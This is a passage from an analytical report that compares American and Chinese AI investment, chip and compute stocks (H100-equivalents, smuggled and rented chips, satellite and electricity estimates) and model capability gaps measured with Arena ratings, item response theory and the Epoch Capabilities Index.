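| The same, with all guidance-fund money from 2000–2023 | 757.3 | 315.8 | 2.4 |

The data on the funds end in 2023, so neither 14 nor 9 is a ratio for 2025. Investment had been rising, so the nine-year average is probably lower than what the funds were investing by 2023. But governments set up fewer funds after 2019, about 115 a year compared with 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and later investments come from new funds. Nobody can tell from these data whether the funds put $10 billion or $40 billion into AI in 2025.

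Double counting is another problem. Of the 9,623 AI firms that received government money, 4,115 also received private money, and those firms make up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio. Quid's definition of a private deal doesn't depend on who the investor is, so if a guidance fund joined private investors in a funding round, the $12.4 billion may already include its contribution. In the extreme case where Quid had counted all the money those firms received, only 48% of the guidance-fund money would be new, and the nine-year version of the ratio would be about 13 instead of 9. The true overlap is probably smaller, since Quid seems to cover far fewer Chinese firms.

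### Public spending on both sides

A comparison that counts Chinese state money should also count American public money. According to Stanford HAI, the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024. Of this, $15.9 billion went through research and other grants, $3.9 billion through contracts, and $0.65 billion through "other transaction agreements", which let agencies fund projects outside the usual purchasing rules.

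Stanford HAI counted spending on a project only from when AI first appeared in the project's records, to avoid exaggerating the total. That total excludes tax breaks, and it misses classified contracts because they don't appear in the public database it draws on.

Federal spending came to about $5.9 billion in 2024. Adding federal spending to American private investment raises the nine-year ratio only from 8.7 to 8.9, so leaving it out makes little difference. The federal total is about a ninth of the $184 billion, but the two aren't equivalent, because the government doesn't get a grant back, while a guidance fund owns shares in the firm and may recover its money or make a profit.

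Chinese public money also reaches AI through channels other than the funds, and comparisons of this spending are even less reliable. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year, more than the American federal government spent on AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 combined. They also cite an estimate that China spent up to $10 billion on AI research and development in 2018, but warn that precise figures are hard to obtain. Methods of identifying AI purchases vary, and the two countries' governments buy different things. For example, governments in China have bought a great deal of facial recognition.

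China's plan for 2026–2030 sets a target of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, about $570 billion at the exchange rate Rhodium's figures imply. This includes things like mobile networks and fibre-optic cables, so it isn't purely an AI budget, and companies may provide much of the money. The yearly average, 760 billion yuan, is less than the 932 billion that Rhodium expects from 13 companies in 2026. Both figures may include some of the same data centres, so adding them together could count those twice.

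### Adjusting for prices

All these comparisons convert yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, which understates what money buys in China, where many things cost less. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) corrects for this by using the exchange rate at which a typical basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. This roughly doubles the dollar value of a sum in yuan.

The adjustment makes sense for spending on things with local prices, such as construction and most salaries, but not for chips, which Chinese companies buy at world prices or higher. It is also doubtful for the salaries of the best AI researchers, who can take jobs abroad, so Chinese companies must compete with what American laboratories offer.

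A data-centre budget covers both equipment and buildings. Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If Rhodium's 13 companies divide their $139 billion in the same way, about $90 billion goes on equipment and needs no adjustment. The other $49 billion goes on buildings and would double to $97 billion. The adjusted total is about $188 billion, and the ratio of American to Chinese capital spending falls from 5.3 to 3.9. Doubling the whole budget would cut the ratio to 2.6, which is too low because it treats servers as if they cost half as much in China.

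Even the figure of 3.9 depends on rough assumptions. Some of the cooling and electrical equipment in data centres trades at world prices, and Chinese companies may divide their budgets differently from Google. Domestic chips have their own prices, and Feng reports that ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on them.

Our World in Data found no price index for AI goods when it tried to adjust AI investment for inflation, so it used American consumer prices instead. The adjusted figures measure what else investors could have bought with the money, but not how much AI they got for it.

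## Counting chips and computing power

Counting chips avoids the problem of differing prices, because a chip does the same arithmetic whatever its buyer paid. But AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts have to convert them into a common unit before adding them up. They also have to find the chips, which is hard in China because American export controls restrict sales of the best ones and give buyers a reason to hide what they have.

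### The H100-equivalent

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. They measure speed in operations on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but quicker to process. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion of these operations a second. Nvidia's newer B200 equals about 2.5 H100e, and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, about 0.76.

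The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a poor measure of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. The H20 is worth only about 0.15 H100e, but it has more and faster memory than the H100. This helps with inference, the work of running a finished model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. According to *Ban the H20*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at its peak than the H100, and the wait between tokens is 25% shorter when it handles only a few requests at once.

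Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. Those chips amount to about 224,000 H100e by arithmetic speed, but 1.8 million by peak token output. The larger number applies only to the kinds of inference the H20 is good at. A fair comparison would also convert American companies' chips by peak token output, and many of those have much faster memory than the H100 too.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a different unit for comparing chips used for inference. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares them by arithmetic speed, memory and how well they communicate with each other. Communication matters because the largest models don't fit on one chip, so several chips have to exchange partial results.

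The world's estimated capacity grows faster when measured in the new unit. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to Epoch's data on chip sales. Agentic inference means running models that work through long tasks step by step. Capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e could do about three-quarters more of this work than a year earlier.

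A count in H100e therefore understates how many AI workers a country can run on newer chips. American companies buy most of the newest chips, so the index probably widens the American lead in inference. China's H20s should narrow that lead, because they are also better at inference than their H100e value implies. Li's growth figures cover the whole world, so they don't show which effect is larger.

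Developers also achieve only part of a chip's peak speed. Well-tuned training typically uses 35–50% of it, and badly tuned work may use 10–20%. Developers probably lose more on Chinese chips because their software is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance, compared with the 76% its specifications suggest, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. DeepSeek's researchers thought they could improve the 910C's performance by rewriting kernels by hand.

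### A count of China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates how many chips are available to Chinese companies by adding up four sources: legal imports, smuggled chips, chips designed by Chinese companies, and chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. The 90% ranges below are the author's judgement of where the true number probably lies.

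| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal chip sales to China are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and its American rival AMD publish accounts. The chips sold changed with the export rules. Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy the A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100, and they bought about 198,000. When Washington restricted it, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections between chips. Chinese companies bought about 237,000 of them in a year. Washington then restricted those too, and Nvidia made the H20. H20s are by far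 the most numerous legal imports but account for slightly less than half of the legal total in H100e.

ChinaTalk put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at 140,000, using an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, which gave a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025 it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, picking a random value from a plausible range for each unknown quantity, calculating the total, and repeating this 200,000 times. The median total was 312,000 H100e. It had been 240,000 before news emerged that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, so this one case raised the estimate by 30%.

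Investigators can also count the same smuggled chip twice. Epoch AI has gathered evidence on chips leaving the legal supply chain and on dealers reselling them inside China, and thinks some chips probably appear in both sets.

**Chinese chips.** Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of this total, with about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the slower 910Bs. Alibaba's chip business is second, with about 70,500 H100e. If each 910C were worth 0.6 H100e, as DeepSeek's tests suggest, the Chinese total would fall by about 109,000 H100e. But Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which would add about 195,000 H100e at the usual conversion rate.

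The estimate for chips rented abroad is the largest of the four and the least certain. The author ran another simulation, covering the data centres that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia and the capacity they rent in America, Europe and elsewhere. The biggest unknown was ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The simulation also multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered sites. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

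ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel long distances. A reader disputed this in a comment on the article and is probably right. During training, the chips communicate mostly with each other, and they are in the same building. An engineer in Beijing can start the run and collect the finished model without slowing it down. The delay would matter if a company tried to train one model on chips in both China and Malaysia. The reader thought Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

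ChinaTalk's range for the total is wider than its four estimates justify. It adds the four lower limits to get 1.8 million and the four upper limits to get 4.8 million, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a 90% range would run from roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million. The wider range may still be safer to use, because the two simulations rest on guesses about things that smugglers and cloud companies conceal.

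A second article, by Nick Corvino, estimated demand instead of supply. It calculated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared their work only after they had finished. Their agreement makes a several-fold error less likely, but the match to the first decimal place is mostly luck, since ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is within a factor of ten of the truth.

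Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 20 million H100e at the time, which puts China's share at about 14%. Excluding the rented chips, China has 1.8 million H100e, or 9%.

### Official Chinese figures

The Chinese government publishes its own totals of computing power in exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Another official figure is 1,882 exaflops.

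Converting these figures to H100e requires knowing their numerical precision, because a chip does more calculations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 does about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so at that precision 1,882 exaflops would equal about 1.9 million H100e and 1,590 exaflops about 1.6 million. These are rough conversions made for this comparison, not published estimates. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China falls between them.

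The match depends on assuming that the official figures refer to 16-bit calculations. If they referred to 8-bit calculations, which an H100 does twice as fast, they would equal only 0.8 to 0.9 million H100e. If they referred to 32-bit calculations, which an H100 does at about 0.07 petaflops, they would equal more than 23 million H100e, more than Epoch's total for the whole world. So 16 bits is the most plausible reading, but 8 bits remains possible.

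Official figures do not all use the same precision. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that the Chinese government's target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025 was for 32-bit calculations. The figure of 1,590 probably uses a different precision, so it does not show that China reached five times its target.

Even at 16 bits, the agreement with ChinaTalk is only weak confirmation, because errors in a government total could cancel out. The total could leave out smuggled chips, which their owners have reason not to report, and include machines that nobody is using.

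### Supercomputer rankings

China holds first place in a much older ranking of computing power. The TOP500 has listed the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by how fast they solve a very large set of equations in a test called High Performance Linpack. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with Chinese-designed processors, took first place at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). El Capitan, which the American government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, fell to second with 1.809 exaflops. LineShine was still first in November (TOP500, 2026).

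An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) notes that people sometimes treat the TOP500 list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess. But the list includes only machines that somebody submits. China had submitted none for three years, while Washington was tightening its chip controls, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Its older machines kept working. Adding up each country's scores in those years could have shown an enormous American lead that mostly reflected China's decision not to take part. Even in November 2026, LineShine was the only big Chinese system that TOP500 reported as new that year.

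The test also measures the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which suit simulations of weather or nuclear explosions, while AI models run mostly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. LineShine uses ordinary processors, without the specialised chips that do this lower-precision arithmetic quickly. On a version of the test that allows lower precision, it came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, and El Capitan came first with 16.7. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said that LineShine's rank did not measure China's position in the AI race.

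The largest AI data centres are missing from the list's top ten, including SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the biggest in the world, and Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Horinger's chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 80 exaflops, ten times what LineShine achieved on the lower-precision test. A machine's peak is always higher than its test result, but that explains only part of this gap. LineShine shows that China can build a very large computer from its own processors, which is evidence about its chip industry rather than its stock of AI compute.

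### Satellite images and electricity

Analysts can see a data centre from space even if its owner doesn't report it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated Horinger's computing power from satellite images. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on and around each building to work out how much heat the units could remove. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the servers can draw.

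The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it has very few cooling towers, and AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones. That left four buildings that could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then looked for signs of activity and saw what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured "ghosts" on some of the fans, which indicate that the fans were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were running, with a capacity of 170 megawatts.

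Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the Ascend chips it had sold about four months earlier, which gave them about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, so Colossus 2 must have more than a million H100e, which is more than all the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count.

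The assumption about chips matters because Huawei's chips need much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computation. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. If Horinger contained typical Nvidia chips, the same buildings could hold roughly 250,000 H100e. Huawei owns the site and presumably uses its own chips there, but the same method would be much less reliable for a site whose owner might have bought smuggled chips.

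Horinger's size doesn't show China's total compute. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Comparing the largest site in each country exaggerates the national gap if China spreads its chips over more and smaller sites than the United States does. The comparison is more useful for judging which country can train the largest models, because a training run needs many chips working closely together.

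Data centres' electricity capacity is another way to compare countries' computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for the research company SemiAnalysis. They put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts and America's at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15. The new totals include data centres that store files and run websites, so they don't show how much of the electricity goes to AI. Huawei's chips also do only about a third as much arithmetic per kilowatt as the world's average AI chip, so America's lead in compute could be much larger than its roughly 2.3-fold lead in electricity capacity.

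### Shares by country

Epoch AI's most recent figures for each country's share of AI compute come from a database, released in October 2026 and described in *AI chips*, that combines customs data with estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute, about seven times China's share of roughly 10%, which includes the chips China makes itself.

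Customs data can miss chips smuggled into China, because smugglers try to avoid declaring where the chips are going. A chip that enters Malaysia legally and then disappears may count as Malaysian. The data also leave out chips that arrived before 2022, but those were too few and too slow to change the shares much.

An older estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on a list of known machines, placed about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. China's share is a third lower in the newer estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because they count different things. The older list includes only large machines that researchers could identify. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch's data on clusters treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so many sites are hard to verify.

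| What the count covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI chips by destination since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk's count, chips inside China only, April 2026 | Not estimated | 9% |
| ChinaTalk's count with rented chips, April 2026 | Not estimated | 14% |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% |

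The electricity shares come from adding up SemiAnalysis's regional totals. All the counts of AI hardware put the United States well ahead. The official Chinese institute's estimate, which put China ahead with 39% of "intelligent computing capacity", is hard to reconcile with these counts. If China's 1,882 exaflops are measured at 16-bit precision and the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, China's share would be under 10%, so the institute must have used a much smaller world total or a different definition.

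### How quickly a count goes out of date

Companies are installing chips so fast that a country's share calculated from an old world total can be quite wrong. The world total passed 15 million H100e in January 2026 and had reached about 20 million when ChinaTalk published in April. Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million by the January total would have given China 19% instead of 14%. Sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, which is more computing power than all the chips ChinaTalk counted inside China.

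The two totals cover slightly different chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the world total includes only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's Chinese total includes chips from smaller Chinese designers as well, which overstates China's share by about a tenth of a percentage point. ChinaTalk also didn't subtract chips that have burned out.

China's own production probably won't close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly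 three times now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

Foreign chips could change the totals much faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk left out China's pending H200 orders because neither government had clearly approved them. A forecast of China's compute for 2027 therefore depends partly on American export policy.

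Satellite images of construction sites can reveal a large increase in a country's compute a year or more before it arrives. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building now under construction should open. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025.

### Who has a rented chip

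More than a third of ChinaTalk's total, about a million H100e, is outside China. ChinaTalk describes the controls on remote access in April 2026 as weak or nonexistent, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell them in China. Since November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

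The new rule affects only counts based on who uses the chips, because it doesn't move any chips or change who owns them. At April's numbers, if Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, their total would drop from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. The compute would then count toward whoever rented the machines next. If that were an American laboratory, the American total would rise by the same amount.

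The loss will be smaller if Washington grants many licences or if Chinese companies find providers that don't comply. ChinaTalk found that smaller cloud companies, or neoclouds, were the least understood part of the market. It had heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking them for capacity but couldn't establish how many neoclouds agreed. The rule could make such deals harder to detect, because both sides would have a reason to hide them. The count of rented chips might then fall by more than their actual use does.

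The rule also can't undo the gains Chinese companies have already made from rented chips. A model ByteDance has trained in Malaysia can run on chips in China or anywhere else.

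## Turning test scores into a gap in months

Test scores avoid the problem of locating chips, because a model gives the same answers whichever country it runs in. But a gap between two scores is hard to interpret for someone who doesn't know the scale. The best American and Chinese models were 39 points apart on Arena in March 2026 and about 5 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in July. Analysts often convert such gaps into months, using several methods that can give quite different answers.

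### Arena and the 2.7%

Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings much like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes. A model with a 400-point lead wins ten votes out of eleven.

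The Next Web reports the ratings behind Stanford HAI's 2.7% lead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, visitors would be expected to prefer Claude's answer to ByteDance's about 56% of the time.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. That division only makes sense if a rating of zero means no ability, as zero metres means no length, and Arena's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%.

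Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the odds of winning do have a natural zero, so a percentage difference in odds is meaningful. Claude's 39-point lead over ByteDance's model meant that its odds of beating any third model were about 25% higher, since 10^(39/400) is about 1.25. This describes how often people prefer Claude's answers and doesn't imply that Claude is 25% better at anything else.

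The Next Web also compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and concludes that the gap has collapsed. But the 2023 figures are differences between scores on benchmarks that run from 0% to 100%, so they are in different units from the 2.7%. The gap may well have shrunk, but this comparison can't show by how much.

### Item response theory

Percentages on a benchmark have a problem of their own. A weak model and a very weak one may both score 0%, and a strong model and a very strong one may both score 100%. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

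σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One extra unit of ability raises its chance to 73%, and a second to 88%. The same improvement therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve, 15 a little higher up, and almost nothing near the top. Arena's formula is the same curve with the rival model's ability in place of the task's difficulty, and one unit of θ corresponds to about 174 Arena points.

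IRT can also compare models that have scores on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have scores on both. This matters because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models score near 100% on them, so the newest and oldest models often have no benchmark in common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies IRT to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. An early version of its method joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, according to Epoch AI. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, model m's expected score on benchmark b is

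σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult (145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain more than twice as large.

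Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale's zero is as arbitrary as Arena's, so percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless too. Epoch says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon that METR, an independent evaluator, measures on software tasks.

Epoch collects benchmark scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It runs its own tests partly because developers may report only flattering results. The index excludes Arena ratings because the method requires scores between 0 and 1.

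Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry revised the method in November 2026. Epoch had previously estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the index on many random resamples of the data. The new method is Bayesian and finds the combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that plausibly fit the benchmark scores. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible capability values, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It uses no information about release dates, companies or compute, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

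The revision gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch compare models directly, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each plausible combination contains a value for every model, so an analyst can count how often one model comes out ahead of another. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poorer test, because the errors in their scores can be related. If both models took a benchmark that is harder than Epoch thinks, both scores are too low, but the difference between them may be about right.

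### Three ways to state the gap

Let U(t) be the highest score that any American model had reached by date t, and F(t) the highest that any Chinese model had reached. "The gap" between the two countries can then mean any of these:

- The **points gap** is U(t) − F(t), the distance between the two best models on that date.
- The **lag** is t − s, where s is the earliest date on which U(s) ≥ F(t). It measures how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.
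- The **wait** is r − t, where r is the earliest date on which F(r) ≥ U(t). It measures how long it will take a Chinese model to reach today's best American score.

Nobody can know how long the wait is until it is over. If it is measured from the leading model's release, it equals scaling01's forward-looking gap. The lag is scaling01's backward-looking gap.

The points gap depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The formula uses an S-curve by convention, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the benchmark data equally well. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, so the step from 150 to 155 might no longer equal the step from 155 to 160. The broad trends would look much the same, but small gaps between particular models could change.

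This objection mostly doesn't apply to the lag, because the lag depends only on which of two scores is higher, and stretching the scale doesn't change their order. Another common way to get a figure in months, dividing a points gap by an annual rate of progress, doesn't have this advantage.

### A worked example

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. The model scores 144.6 in the table that Epoch AI published with its estimate of the gap between the United States and China. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore lagged by 7.5 months.

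Counting from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, the lag is 11.4 months. Epoch's score is for the version released in April 2025, so the release date is safer for comparing public models. But the announcement shows that OpenAI had a similar system months before outsiders could test it.

An earlier American model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025, scored 144.0, which is 0.6 below DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which would make the lag 8.2 months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 in September, at 145.3, but this doesn't change the lag in December because o3 was also the first American model to reach 145.3.

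The uncertainty in DeepSeek-V3.2's score matters much more. Its 90% interval runs from 141.0 to 147.2. If its true score were 141.0, the first American match would be OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, and the lag would be 11.5 months. If it were 147.2, o3 would fall short. The first match would be o3-pro, which was released on 10 June 2025 and scores 148.75 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the lag would be 5.7 months. Allowing for errors in the American scores would widen this range of lags.

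| Choice | Lag of DeepSeek-V3.2 (months) |
|---|---|
| From o3's release | 7.5 |
| From o3's announcement | 11.4 |
| Counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as equal | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 at the bottom of its interval | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 at the top of its interval | 5.7 |

The other method divides the points gap by the number of points the frontier gains each year. The best American model on 1 December 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0, 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data* puts the frontier's pace at about 15.5 points a year, which makes the gap 7.3 months. A later analysis by Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year, which makes the gap 8.0 months.

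Both results are close to the 7.5 months counted from o3's release, but the methods won't always agree. By September 2026 Epoch had revised DeepSeek-V3.2's score up to 146.5 and Gemini 3 Pro's down to 153.1. That shrank the gap from 9.4 points to 6.6, which is 5.6 months at 14 points a year. The lag counted from o3's release was still 7.5 months, because o3, now at 147.1, remained the first American model to reach DeepSeek-V3.2's score.

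### Epoch's estimate and the latest scores

Epoch estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, when its data ended. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier over that period was American. The longest gap was between OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to match it, in May 2024.

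Epoch says it takes the best Chinese score on each day and calculates how long it had been since the leading American model scored the same or worse. This seems to count from an earlier date than the lag formula does. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.4 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.3 in December. The formula counts from o1, the first American model to reach R1's score, which gives a lag of about one month. A minimum of four months makes sense only if Epoch counts from o1-mini, the last American record-holder that R1 beat. American models passed R1's level at some point between those two releases, so one month and four months are lower and upper limits on the lag.

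Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model in the data that Epoch used in September 2026, at 157.3. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March 2026 and scored 158.6. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so its lag was 4.4 months. The lag would be 7.1 months if Kimi K3's score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, 154.7, and 2.8 months if it were at the top, 159.7.

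The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. By 1 September it had reached 5.9 months, because no Chinese model in the data had beaten Kimi K3. The formula gives an average lag of 6.3 months for January to August 2026. In November two American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. If no Chinese model had passed Kimi K3 by 5 December, the lag would have been nine months, twice the July figure.

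The September data also show how long it took Chinese models to match each American record since September 2024.

| First Chinese model to match | American record-holders it matched | Months after their release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (July 2025) | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2, 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | o3, o3-pro | 9.4, 7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 8.0, 6.0 |
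| Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 7.1, 5.3 |
| None by 1 September 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | More than 5.9, 4.3 and 2.8 |

The ten completed waits average 6.5 months, slightly less than Epoch's seven. This average may be a little too low, because it leaves out the three American models that no Chinese model had matched. Some matches are also very close. Qwen3 Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score.

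The time until a Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, can only be projected. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind it. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, or about 17 a year measured from DeepSeek-V3.2. At those rates, a Chinese model would reach 162.5 three and a half to five months after Kimi K3, in roughly November or December 2026.

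As with the task lengths that scaling01 projected, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier score rose by about 6 points a year, so seven months of progress equaled 3.5 points. At the newer rate of 14 points a year, seven months equals about 8 points.

The gap in months also depends on which follower and period are chosen. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. But the frontier moved unusually fast that spring, gaining 5.5 points in the 11 weeks between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the long-run rate may overstate the recent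 gap in months.

The true gap may also be larger than any of these figures. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index could understate how far those models trail closed ones.

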